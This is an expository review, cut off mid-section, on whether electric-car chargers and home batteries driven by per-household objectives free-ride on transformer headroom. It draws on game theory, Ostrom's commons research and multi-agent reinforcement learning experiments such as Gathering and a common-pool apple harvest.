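# Do AI agents with personal objectives free-ride on shared grid capacity? Evidence from sequential social dilemmas, experiments and deployed systems

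## Shared grid goods, personal objectives and social dilemmas

In North America, the last transformer between the power network and the home often serves as few as five or ten households. Suppose one serves ten, each with an electric car and software that charges it as the owner asked. One owner wants the cheapest electricity, and another wants the battery at 80 percent by 7 a.m. A home charger typically draws about 7 kilowatts (kW), far more than an air conditioner or an oven, so ten running together add 70 kW. If the transformer can carry 50 kW and the households use 15 kW overnight, the other 35 kW is *headroom*, the capacity left after ordinary household demand. That is enough to charge five cars at a time. If each car needs two hours and electricity is cheap from midnight to 6 a.m., five cars could charge from midnight to 2 a.m. and the other five from 2 to 4 a.m., all at the lowest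 price. But if all ten programs start charging at midnight, the transformer carries 85 kW, which is 70 percent over its limit.

The household count and the charger's draw come from *Smooth Operator?* (Rapson and Shaffer, 2025), a paper on electric cars and local networks. The other figures are round numbers for illustration. In this example, the overload at 12:01 doesn't cause an outage, and the ten owners notice nothing that night. Rapson and Shaffer explain that an overload typically heats the transformer and wears it out sooner, and that the network operator pays for the early replacement.

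Grid planners have always counted on neighbours peaking at different times. Ten homes that all drew the most their wiring allows at once would need a transformer of 384 kilovolt-amperes (roughly, kilowatts), and no utility installs one that large. Planners instead use a diversity factor, which is the sum of customers' individual peaks divided by the peak of the group. If 24 households each draw 2 kW for one hour a day, the factor is 24 when their hours all differ and 1 when they all coincide. Software that reacts to the same price at the same minute pushes the factor towards 1.

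Economists studied this kind of problem in fisheries and irrigation long before it arose in electric car charging. But programs now make many of the choices, with each program acting for one customer.

### Agents with a personal objective

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its *personal objective* is the goal it pursues for its own user. An agent doesn't need a neural network, and a lot of equipment already in garages fits the definition.

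Ohme, a British maker of car chargers, lets some customers choose between saving money and reaching a charge target on its app's charging screen. Ohme's *Prioritise savings or your target with Intelligent Octopus Go* (2026) describes the two settings, which are for customers on a tariff with six cheap hours a day. "Prioritise savings" stops charging after six hours, whatever the battery level. "Prioritise charge target", the default, continues until the car reaches the owner's target, and the owner pays the peak rate for the extra hours. The charger also measures the whole home's consumption and slows down when the total nears the limit of the main fuse. The software therefore already manages a small capacity limit, but only the home's own.

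The electricity supplier helps set this device's schedule, so the device doesn't serve only its owner's interests. Octopus Energy justifies the supplier's role by saying that if millions of drivers plug in at 6 p.m., "the power grid will buckle" (*Intelligent Octopus Go*, 2026). But a supplier's schedule may not protect the transformer on a particular street. Rapson and Shaffer point out that companies reselling electricity over somebody else's wires have little reason to prevent local overloads, since they don't pay for them.

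Home batteries offer more settings. The Powerwall has one mode that stores solar power for the night and another, described in Tesla's *Savings Mode*, that charges when electricity is cheap and supplies the home when it is expensive. A slider sets how much energy stays in reserve for a power cut. Tesla ships the battery with the solar mode on and the reserve at 20 percent, and warns that neither mode can run with the reserve at 100 percent. According to Tesla's *Savings Mode User Guide*, the battery uses an energy forecast "tailored to your home". The guide's sample day, which resembles the ten-home example but with a single home, includes a Tesla car charging from midnight, when the off-peak period begins. SolarEdge sells a similar set of "AI-powered" modes, including one that only keeps the battery full for an outage.

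Owners do not always choose freely among these objectives. LPEA, an electricity co-operative in Colorado, pays a rebate on home batteries only if customers select the savings profile (LPEA, 2025). The objective is still personal in the sense that the battery minimises one household's bill. The utility pays customers to choose it over the alternatives because a battery that discharges at expensive hours also helps the utility.

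### What the neighbours share

A *public good* benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide it, and one person's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. A *common-pool resource* is also open to the whole group, but each unit that one member uses is lost to the others. *Free-riding* means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to provide it, because contributing is not in the individual's interest. When enough people free-ride, the result is *under-provision*, in which contributions fall below the level that would be best for the group. With a common-pool resource, the same incentive leads to overuse. Pless and Schiele describe a case in which firms pay bribes to get an electricity connection. Each bribe may be rational for the firm, but together the connections overload the grid.

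Kiesling and Giberson (2004), in *Is Network Reliability A Public Good?*, noted that people often call grid reliability a public good but seldom examine the claim. Kiesling (2026), in *The promise and perils of exclusion*, argues that reliability in high-voltage transmission looks like a public good while the grid is stable, but becomes a common-pool resource under congestion, when one user's consumption limits another's. For households at the end of the line, it still resembles a public good. *Market design for system security in low-carbon electricity grids* (2020) rejects a single label and treats the services that keep a grid secure as a basket of goods whose character varies by place and time. That seems right, and it means considering each shared good separately.

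Transformer headroom is a common-pool resource. A utility cannot easily keep a connected house from drawing on it, and a kilowatt that one car takes is unavailable to the neighbour's. Kiesling separates problems of appropriation, where users run down a finite stock, from problems of timing and spacing, where the harm comes from simultaneous use. Headroom, unlike a fishery, presents the second kind of problem, because ten agents may compete for it at midnight while at 3 a.m. it may be worth nothing to anyone. Adding capacity is slow and expensive. Rapson and Shaffer cite an estimate that US utilities wait up to two years for a transformer, at prices that rose by 400 to 900 percent in three years.

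Flexibility is the willingness to move demand to another hour. Pelka, Preuß and colleagues write that households with cars or heat pumps can help to prevent peaks that the existing grid cannot cover. A household that waits until 2 a.m. reduces the load on the transformer for all ten homes, including the nine that did not wait. Its flexibility is therefore a contribution to a public good, and the prediction is that households will contribute too little. Shifting a kilowatt is the same act as leaving a kilowatt of headroom unused, so if a neighbour's agent immediately takes that headroom, the group gains nothing from the contribution.

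*Ride-through* means staying connected to the grid during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. It matters most for very large consumers. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* describes how, on July 22, 2026, a fault on one transmission line led data centres in Northern Virginia to switch to their backup supplies. This took roughly 3,000 megawatts of demand off the grid, and frequency spiked across the whole eastern network. A stable frequency is about as close to a pure public good as the grid offers, because every connected machine gets the same one, but a facility that stays connected exposes itself to a disturbed supply. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, wants to make ride-through compulsory for one class of large consumer. As justification, its *TAC Report* (2026) cites many events since October 2022 in which such consumers dropped off during ordinary voltage disturbances.

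Money for upgrades differs from the other shared grid goods because customers contribute through bills they cannot refuse. RMI's *How to Leverage Cost Allocation to Enable Rapid, Affordable, and Equitable Electrification* compares two ways of sharing the cost. Spreading it over all customers is simple, but people who gain nothing from an upgrade help to pay for it. Charging the customers who caused it is more exact but may need complicated metering. Under a California statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, utilities recover certain home-charging upgrade costs from all residential customers. Such a fund works like a common-pool resource because each household can draw on it while the others cover the rest of the cost.

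### The dilemma with two players

Buckley and Llerena turned peak electricity use into a laboratory game, which makes the conflict easy to put in numbers. In Buckley and Llerena (2018), *Demand response as a common pool resource game*, four households each start with 100 points and choose how many units of electricity to use. A household that uses x units, in a group that uses X in total, ends up with

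100 − x + x(13 − 0.1X)

Each unit costs 1 point and brings 13 points of comfort, minus a loss that grows with the group's total and represents voltage drops and brief power cuts. Self-interested households settle on 24 units each and earn 158 points apiece. If they all limited themselves to 15 units, each would earn 190 points.

Now cut the game to two households with the same formula. The best joint choice is 30 units each and the selfish one is 40. Let those be the only options, and call them *cooperate* and *defect*. Four payoffs describe everything that can happen to one household:

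- R, the reward when both cooperate: 280
- P, the punishment when both defect: 260
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector: 250
- T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator: 300

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the conditions under which such a game is a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S). The electricity game narrowly meets the last of these, with 560 against 550. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be *greed*, *fear* or both. Greed (T > R) means that defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one. Fear (P > S) means that mutual defection is better than being the only cooperator. The electricity game has both, as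 does the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this kind. Two related games have one each.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-household electricity game | 280 | 260 | 250 | 300 | yes | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

Two fast chargers are in a game of Chicken if they share a circuit that trips when both run at full power. Each does best if only the other slows down, but slowing down alone is still better than tripping the circuit. Two households are in a Stag Hunt if they can avoid paying for a bigger transformer only if both move their charging to an inconvenient hour. Each would want to move if the other did, but may still refuse because a household that moves alone charges at the inconvenient hour and still has to pay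 for the transformer.

Fear and greed call for different remedies. A household that would defect only out of fear needs assurance that the others will cooperate. A greedy household is most tempted to defect when it has that assurance, so it has to face a price or a rule.

### Learning agents

The agents in most of the relevant simulations do not start with a strategy. They acquire one by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error: the agent acts, its environment changes, it receives a number, and it adjusts so as to receive higher numbers in future. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the standard example, Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how well things will go if it takes action a in situation s, and corrects it after every step:

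new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, and the last term is the estimated value of the best action in the situation s′ that followed. The learning rate α sets how fast the estimates change. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

That number r is the *reward*, which expresses the agent's personal objective mathematically. For a bill-minimising charger, it might be minus the cost of electricity in each quarter-hour, with a large penalty if the battery isn't charged enough by 7 a.m. It includes transformer wear only if the designer adds a term for it. Designers can also make the agents a team by giving them all one common reward, such as the group's total. Du and colleagues use "mixed-motive" to describe agents with separate rewards that partly align and partly conflict. Agents that serve different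 households are in this situation by default.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. It can be as simple as "start when the price drops" or as complex as a neural network with a million parameters that maps the hour, the price and the battery level to a probability for each action. Training changes the policy but not the reward.

With several agents in one environment, the model becomes a *Markov game*, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state after all agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. For the ten homes, the state would include the hour, the price, the household load and the charge in every battery, though each agent would see only part of it. The two-household game above is the special case with a single state. Leibo and colleagues used the larger model because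 real cooperation happens over time. A charger that waits on most nights and rushes on a few can't be classed as a cooperator or a defector from any single moment. In a *sequential social dilemma*, the payoffs R, P, S and T therefore result from whole policies instead of a single choice between two actions.

### One overload, several explanations

Back on the street, the transformer is carrying 85 kW. At least three different situations would produce that reading.

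In the first case, each owner benefits slightly from an early start, because they might need the car at 3 a.m., and all the utility's customers pay for the wear. Every agent then gains by starting at midnight whatever the others do, which is free-riding.

In the second case, the crowding disrupts the agents' own charging. Ohme's units pause when the voltage at the property falls below 207 volts. If ten cars charging at once lower the voltage that far, an agent that moved to 2 a.m. would charge without interruption, and its owner would be better off. All ten start at midnight only because that is the software's default. This is a *coordination failure*, a poor joint outcome in which at least one agent could do better for itself by acting differently.

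In the third situation, which is probably common, a bill-minimising agent neither gains nor loses by waiting, because charging costs the same at midnight and 2 a.m. Under a flat tariff, it costs the same at every hour. *Designing Distribution Network Tariffs in the US* (Turk et al., 2025) reports that utilities in almost all US states recover delivery costs without regard to the hour of use, which leaves drivers no incentive to avoid the hours when the network is full. A random delay in the charging software would prevent the midnight peak and cost the owners nothing.

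A coordination problem on the grid can easily be mistaken for a tragedy of the commons, because both can overload transformers. In the best-known field experiment on the subject, *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that *time-of-use pricing*, which sets different prices for fixed periods of the day, moved charging into the cheap hours and created *shadow peaks*, new and larger peaks of simultaneous charging. They call this a "coordination problem" and found that central scheduling removed it.

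Evidence of free-riding has to show that an agent would have earned less if it had used less capacity or waited longer while the others carried on as before, and that the whole group would have done better if all had held back. Strain on the equipment is not enough to show this.

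## What game theory predicts for agents that share a transformer

Suppose the transformer that serves the ten homes is already at its limit in the early evening. Each car that charges at that time causes $1.00 of extra wear, while a car that waits until night causes none. The ten households split the cost of wear equally. Waiting costs a household $0.20, because the car's owner occasionally wants to drive at 9 p.m. These amounts are made up for illustration.

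Delaying costs an agent's owner $0.20 and saves them $0.10, their one-tenth share of the avoided transformer wear, for a net loss of $0.10. The table shows one household's result for a night, compared with a night when no agent delays.

| Neighbours that delay | This agent delays | This agent charges at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$0.10 | $0.00 |
| 4 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| 9 | $0.80 | $0.90 |

The agent earns $0.10 more by charging at once, whatever its neighbours do. Ten bill-minimising agents will therefore all charge at once, and every household misses the $0.80 it would have gained if all had waited. The game has both greed and fear, because an agent gets $0.90 if it alone refuses to wait and loses $0.10 if it alone waits. Everyone charging at once is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

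Waiting is better for an agent than free-riding if fewer than five homes share the transformer. With four homes, each one's share of the avoided wear is $0.25, which is more than the $0.20 that waiting costs. With five, the agent breaks even. In a group of ten, a payment of more than $0.10 per delay also makes waiting worthwhile. If the households fund a payment of $0.11 themselves, each puts in and gets back the same amount, and the group avoids $10.00 of wear.

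### Small groups and unequal shares

The threshold of five follows from a rule in Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that somebody will probably provide a shared good if F > C/V, where V is the good's value to the whole group, C is its cost and F is the fraction of the value that goes to one member. On the street, C/V is 0.20/1.00, or one fifth, and F is one divided by the number of homes.

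The rule depends on each member's share, and group size matters only because larger groups usually mean smaller shares. If one large household paid 30 percent of the wear bill, its agent would delay even in a group of ten, and the other nine would benefit without delaying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He also found that voluntary action gives the best result for the group when members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as its benefits. If the ten households split the $0.20 cost of every delay equally, each would pay $0.02 and gain $0.10, and all the agents would delay.

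Olson argued that a sensible member of a large group would not contribute merely for fear that its refusal would lead others to quit, because nobody would notice one missing contribution or change plans over it. He concluded that larger groups fall further short of the best level of provision.

Delaying is all or nothing in the street example, so theory predicts that nobody contributes. When households can choose how much to contribute, theory predicts that they contribute something, but too little. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models households that divide their money between themselves and a shared good, each taking the others' contributions as fixed. Under weak assumptions, the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

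Suppose ten households each have $110 to divide between their own spending and a neighbourhood battery, and each household's satisfaction is the money it keeps multiplied by the total battery fund. In equilibrium, each household gives $10, and the fund reaches $100. If each gave $55, the fund would reach $550 and everyone's satisfaction would roughly triple.

Small interventions achieve little in this model. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list among its results that a lump-sum tax on givers, spent on the shared good, crowds out private gifts dollar for dollar. If the utility takes $5 from each of the ten households and adds it to the battery fund, each household cuts its own gift from $10 to $5, and the fund stays at $100. Moving money from one giver to another doesn't change the total either. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and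 Varian*, show that this second result holds only while the same people keep contributing, so the total can change if a transfer makes a giver stop.

The model predicts people's giving poorly. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that, under the model, the fraction of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. This contradicts what is known about charity, and Andreoni concluded that people must have other motives for giving. A charger that minimises a bill has no other motives unless somebody programs them in, so the theory may describe such software better than it describes donors.

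### When waiting costs nothing

Now suppose the owners don't care when their cars charge, as long as they are ready by 7 a.m. Electricity is cheap from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., each car needs two hours at 7 kW, and the transformer has 21 kW of headroom all night. Three cars can charge at a time, so twelve can charge over the eight hours. But if ten cars start together, they draw 70 kW, more than three times the headroom.

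If each car beyond the third in a two-hour slot causes $1.00 of wear, which the households again split equally, then starting all ten cars at 11 p.m. causes $7.00 of wear. An agent that moves its car to 1 a.m. avoids $1.00 of this, and its owner saves $0.10 at no cost. Other agents can gain in the same way until no slot holds more than three cars, so starting all ten at 11 p.m. is a coordination failure.

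The agents have no conflict of interest here, but they have to settle on compatible choices. Of the 1,048,576 ways to assign ten cars to four slots, 218,400 avoid overload, so agents that each pick a slot at random avoid it on only about one night in five. But random choice still cuts the average number of excess cars from seven to 1.3, which removes about four fifths of the wear without payment or communication.

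A general test for telling the two problems apart is whether one agent would gain by changing its behaviour while the others carry on as before. If it would, the poor outcome is a coordination failure. If it would lose by holding back, even though everyone would be better off if all held back, the agents are free-riding.

In a Stag Hunt, the test needs a second step, which is to check the good outcome as well as the bad one. An example is a street that avoids paying for a new transformer only if all ten agents delay. When nobody delays, no agent gains by delaying alone, which looks like free-riding. But when all ten delay, no agent gains by quitting either, provided it would rather wait than pay its share of the new transformer.

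The answer also depends on the agent's objective. The agent gains $0.10 by moving only if the household's bill includes a charge for wear and the software takes that charge into account. Otherwise the agent has no preference between the slots.

The overload needs a different fix in each game. If the ten agents are given a timetable in the overnight game, each does best by following it as long as the others do. In the early-evening game, every agent would gain by breaking the timetable, so it would need a payment or a penalty to enforce it.

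### Congestion games

The overnight game is a *congestion game*, in which each player chooses among shared resources and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (Rosenthal, 1973) proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice instead of randomising. Many other games have no equilibrium of this kind.

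The agents eventually stop moving because every move that benefits the agent making it also lowers a single total. Suppose a car's delay equals the number of cars in its slot, because crowding slows charging. A slot with n cars then contributes 1 + 2 + … + n to the total. With all ten cars in one slot, the total is 55. If one car moves to an empty slot, its delay falls from 10 to 1 and the total falls by the same 9, to 46. With four slots, the total can't go below 18, which it reaches when the slots hold three, three, two and two cars. Each selfish move lowers the total by at least 1, so the agents must stop after at most 37 moves. They end up well spread out, although none of them was trying to help the group.

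This argument holds only if the agents move one at a time. If all ten notice that 1 a.m. is free and move there together, the total is still 55 and the peak has only shifted by two hours.

*Charging Games in Networks of Electrical Vehicles* (Beaude, Lasaulce and Hennebel, 2015) applies this reasoning to a residential transformer. In its model, each car chooses a starting time and then charges without interruption, and its owner's cost rises with the transformer's total load during those hours. A pure-strategy equilibrium always exists but may not be unique. In an example with three cars and six time slots, two different load patterns are both equilibria. When there are so many cars that each one has a negligible effect on the total load, there is only one equilibrium load pattern. If the cars are also identical and the other household load meets certain conditions, that pattern minimizes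 the network's cost.

For a small number of cars, Beaude and colleagues had no such proof and used simulations with up to 20 cars. The loss from selfish choices generally shrank as they added cars, though it rose and fell depending on how neatly the charging times fitted into the window. Their optimistic results rest on the assumption that drivers pay more when their own transformer is busy, but very few households have a tariff like that.

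### The price of anarchy

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. The *price of anarchy* measures how bad as the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any plan could achieve. A value of 1 means that selfish behaviour does no harm.

The standard example of the price of anarchy can be adapted to car charging. A very large number of cars each choose between charging in the evening and charging at night. Evening charging always costs $1, while night charging costs, in dollars, the fraction of cars that choose it, so it costs $0.50 if half of them do. Since the night is never more expensive than the evening, all the cars choose it and pay $1 each. If half had charged in the evening, the average cost would have been $0.75, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.75, or 4/3.

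*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proves that when drivers each choose the fastest route through a road network, the worst possible ratio of their total delay to the minimum total delay is 4/3, provided delay is a linear function of traffic. With steeper functions, the ratio can grow without limit. If the night price in the example is the fourth power of the fraction, the ratio is 2.15. This is a concern for transformers because their insulation ages faster as they get hotter, so wear doesn't rise linearly with load.

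They also proved that, for any delay function that never falls as traffic rises, selfish users have a total delay no greater than perfectly coordinated users would have with twice as much traffic. A network with enough spare capacity therefore loses little when its users don't coordinate. With 70 kW of spare capacity overnight, the ten cars could all start charging at 11 p.m. without a problem.

However, the theorem assumes many small users. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that it still holds with a few large users if they can divide their load among several routes, but can fail if each must put its whole load on one route. In their example with two such users, the total delay is less than 4 in the best outcome but can be arbitrarily large at equilibrium. The street has few, large agents, since a single 7 kW car takes a third of the headroom. Chargers that can pause and resume are closer to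 the case where users can divide their load than chargers that must run without a break.

Prices can remove the inefficiency altogether. Under a *marginal-cost price*, each user pays for its own use plus the extra cost it imposes on everyone else. If c(x) is the cost per user when x users are present, the price is c(x) + x × c′(x), where c′(x) is the rate at which that cost rises as users are added. The night price in the example doubles from x to 2x, and the cars then split evenly because 2x equals 1 when x is one half. Roughgarden and Tardos restate an older result that, for a broad class of costs, the best plan is always an equilibrium under such prices. *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) examines this kind of pricing as an economic way to influence selfish users.

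For the early-evening game, the marginal-cost price is a charge of $0.90 per car, which covers the wear that the other nine households pay for. A charge of $0.15 would also change the agents' behaviour if waiting costs $0.20, but the full charge works better when waiting costs some households more than others. A household that would lose $0.50 by waiting would still start early under a $0.15 charge but would wait under a $0.90 charge. Waiting is the better outcome because an early start costs the street $1.00. A nurse on night shifts who would lose $3.00 by waiting would pay the $0.90 and start at once, which is also the better outcome.

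Time-of-use prices lack this property because the price at 11 p.m. is the same whether one car or ten cars start charging then. Such a tariff can therefore create the shadow peaks measured in field experiments.

### Charging games

In a *charging game*, each car picks the charging schedule that minimises its own bill, and the price in each hour rises with total demand in that hour. *On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games* (Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros, 2018) allows cars to differ in how much energy they need, when they are plugged in and how fast they can charge. It compares the equilibrium with the schedule that gives the lowest total electricity bill for the cars and all other demand.

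If the price is proportional to demand, or to any fixed power of demand, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as the fleet grows. The excess over 1 shrinks at least as fast as one divided by the square root of the number of cars. This happens because selfish agents and an ideal planner favour the same hours. The agents shift their charging towards hours with a lower price, and the planner would shift it towards hours with a lower marginal cost. When the price is proportional to the k-th power of demand, the marginal cost is k + 1 times the price in every hour, so the hours with the lowest price also have the lowest marginal cost.

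Other price rules can break this match. In one simulation, Paccagnan and colleagues fixed the price from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. and let it rise with demand from 2 a.m. to 10 a.m. The price of anarchy settled near 1.33, as in the evening-and-night example. Adding ordinary household demand reduced it, while giving the cars different energy needs made little difference. In *Price of anarchy in electric vehicle charging control games*, Deori, Margellos and Prandini (2016) found that when the price is a constant plus a term proportional to demand, the game has one equilibrium for any number of cars, and its cost approaches the optimum as the number grows.

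Selfish agents do better in large groups in these results, which seems to contradict Olson. The street and the charging game differ in who bears the burden of congestion. On the street, all the households share the harm from one agent's early start, so each agent bears less of the harm it does as the group grows. In a charging game, an agent pays the congested price for every unit it uses, however many others there are. As the fleet grows, each agent also loses any power to move the price to its own advantage.

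The favourable theorems also concern minimising a whole population's electricity bill, not protecting the transformer on any one street. Ten cars barely affect a regional price, and that price does not reflect the load on their transformer. A fleet could therefore charge at almost the lowest possible total bill while overloading the transformers on particular streets. To protect a transformer, the price would have to depend on that transformer's load.

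### Neighbours who meet every night

The calculations so far treat each night as a separate game, but the same ten homes share the transformer for years. Suppose that each agent delays as long as all the others have done so, and stops delaying for good once any agent refuses. An agent that refuses gets $0.90 instead of $0.80 that night and nothing afterwards. The agent therefore does better by cooperating if it values a dollar tomorrow at more than about 11 cents today, as almost any household would.

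Monitoring is the harder requirement. The agents must know that somebody refused, and a high reading at the transformer shows this but doesn't identify who. The ten programs would also have to respond to the refusal. Chargers that act only on a price and a departure time can neither detect a refusal nor respond to one.

Punishing free-riders is also costly. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that one party to an exchange can stop the other from free-riding by refusing to go along, but contributors in a large group can't do the same without harming their own interests. On the street, if three agents delay and seven refuse, each of the three households still gains $0.10 a night and each of the seven gains $0.30. The three could stop delaying in protest, but they would lose their own gains too.

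People have often solved such problems in practice. In a 1968 essay, the biologist Garrett Hardin described herders who each add animals to a common pasture until it is ruined, and argued that the remedy is private ownership or coercion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied with field evidence from communities that had managed shared resources for generations under their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, villagers could send only as many cows to the common alpine pasture in summer as they could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine.

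Ostrom's account of the fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, is even closer to the charging problem. The fishers used to fight over the best spots. They drew up a list of sites, assigned them by lot and moved along by one site each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site would be there to catch any intruder, so monitoring took almost no extra effort.

Ostrom's evidence shows that Hardin's conclusion doesn't follow when users can observe each other, make rules and punish violations with little effort. Some of the communities she studied failed, so users won't always organise themselves. The owners of ten car chargers may never have discussed the transformer. Their utility has the meter data and is in a better position to run a rotation.

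### What equilibrium theory leaves open

At a Nash equilibrium, no agent has a reason to change its behavior alone, but the concept doesn't explain how agents get there. *Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018) first looks for conditions under which every equilibrium is efficient, then designs algorithms that guide agents to one. Chargers from competing manufacturers don't run a common algorithm of that kind, and if they all respond to last night's crowding at the same time, they can keep crowding into one time slot after another.

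A learner also doesn't know the payoff table. It receives a reward each night, but nine other learners are changing their behaviour too, so the same action may earn a high reward on Monday and a low one on Tuesday. In the one-night game, delaying is always worse by $0.10, and a competent learner will probably discover this. The overnight game has hundreds of thousands of good assignments, and the theory gives no reason to expect one over another.

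Finding all the equilibria of a charging game is hard in general, even with complete information, so Paccagnan and colleagues compared the optimum with one equilibrium instead of the worst one in their simulations. Repeating the game adds many more equilibria. If agents are patient and monitoring is good, both delaying every night and never delaying can be equilibria. Which equilibrium a group of learning agents reaches depends on the learning algorithm, the starting point and what each agent can observe. Experiments are needed to show whether such agents learn to reciprocate at all.

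## What selfish deep reinforcement learners do in simulated dilemmas

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind began to study selfish learning agents in small video games. The agents move around a grid of squares, collect apples worth one point each and can interfere with one another. Each agent is an *independent learner*, which means it learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. Its personal objective is to collect apples, and its reward doesn't reflect how the others do.

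### Which policies count as cooperation

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma (SSD) as a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. A researcher assigns policies to these sets by choosing a measurable behaviour and two thresholds. For chargers, the behaviour could be the share of its energy that a car draws while the transformer is over its limit. Policies below 10 percent might count as cooperative and policies above 50 percent as defecting. Those in between would belong to neither set.

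A policy's long-run payoff is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the agent's rewards at each step and γ is the discount factor. R, P, S and T keep their earlier meanings, with the long-run payoffs of whole policies in place of the payoffs of single choices. The game is an SSD if these four numbers meet the conditions for a social dilemma from at least one starting state.

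No formula gives the payoff of a neural network's policy in a game like this, so Leibo and colleagues drew policies from the two sets, played them against each other and averaged the scores until the averages settled. These averages make up an ordinary two-by-two payoff table.

### Gathering

In Gathering, two players compete for one patch of apples. An apple reappears a fixed time after a player eats it. Each player can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game after two hits. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Both players learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the values Q(s, a) when there are too many situations to list in a table.

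Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps under a range of settings. When apples reappeared quickly, the agents mostly left each other alone. They fired at each other more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Most of the social dilemmas that resulted were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, fired at rivals more often because firing takes time now but brings extra apples later. In the repeated game between neighbours, patience supports cooperation, but only because the neighbours respond to what the others did before.

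Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, because aiming at a moving player is harder to learn than picking apples. But in Wolfpack, a companion game in which two wolves earn more if they catch their prey together, agents with larger networks cooperated more, because hunting together was the harder skill. Greater capability therefore has no fixed effect on cooperation. A simple payoff table would not show this, because both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

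Like spare grid capacity, the apples in the Gathering game come back on schedule however many the players take. But the harmful behaviour in the game is attacking a rival, and a charger can't switch off a neighbouring charger.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

A two-by-two table covers only two players, so it can't describe a street of ten homes. For larger groups, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a *Schelling diagram*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate. One line shows the remaining player's payoff if it cooperates, and a second line shows its payoff if it defects.

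R_c(m) and R_d(m) are the average payoffs to a cooperator and a defector when m players cooperate in total. The two lines show R_c(k + 1) and R_d(k), where k is the number of other players who cooperate. The vertical gap between the lines is what one player gains by switching. The slope of each line shows how much a player making that choice benefits when one more of the others cooperates.

The game is an SSD if each player does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and better than when cooperating among defectors, and if there is fear or greed. Fear means the defection line is above the cooperation line at the left, where few others cooperate, and greed means it is above at the right, where most do.

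| Game | Better choice when few others cooperate | Better choice when most others cooperate | Where selfish players can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defect | defect | nobody cooperates |
| Chicken | cooperate | defect | some cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | defect | cooperate | everyone or nobody cooperates |

The earlier table of payoffs for ten homes can be plotted as a Schelling diagram, in which the line for charging at once is always $0.10 above the line for delaying.

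### Twelve agents and a field of apples

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which overuse is the central problem. Apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 percent chance of growing a new apple if more than four are nearby, a 1 percent chance if one or two are, and no chance if none are. A patch that the players strip bare therefore stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

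A single DQN agent learned to harvest apples without exhausting the field, but twelve agents learning together did not, at least at first. For about 900 rounds they collected plenty of apples, partly because they were still clumsy. Then they became efficient enough to strip the field about halfway through each round. At the worst point they collected fewer than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

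From about round 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. It recovered because fewer players were harvesting at any moment, not because the agents had learned restraint. They had learned to use a beam that removes another player for 25 steps. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the field much less sustainably. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. That agent drove the others out of a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than they did, while they exhausted most of the rest of the field.

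A Schelling diagram shows the incentives behind the fighting. Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for all twelve agents to use it. But the average harvest was highest when only five did.

The recovery came from excluding other users, which household chargers cannot do, so it is weak evidence that selfish chargers will learn to share a transformer.

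### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues built two five-player games that pose *intertemporal* dilemmas, in which defection brings an immediate reward and does its damage later. Players can fine each other, which takes 1 point from the player imposing the fine and 50 from the target.

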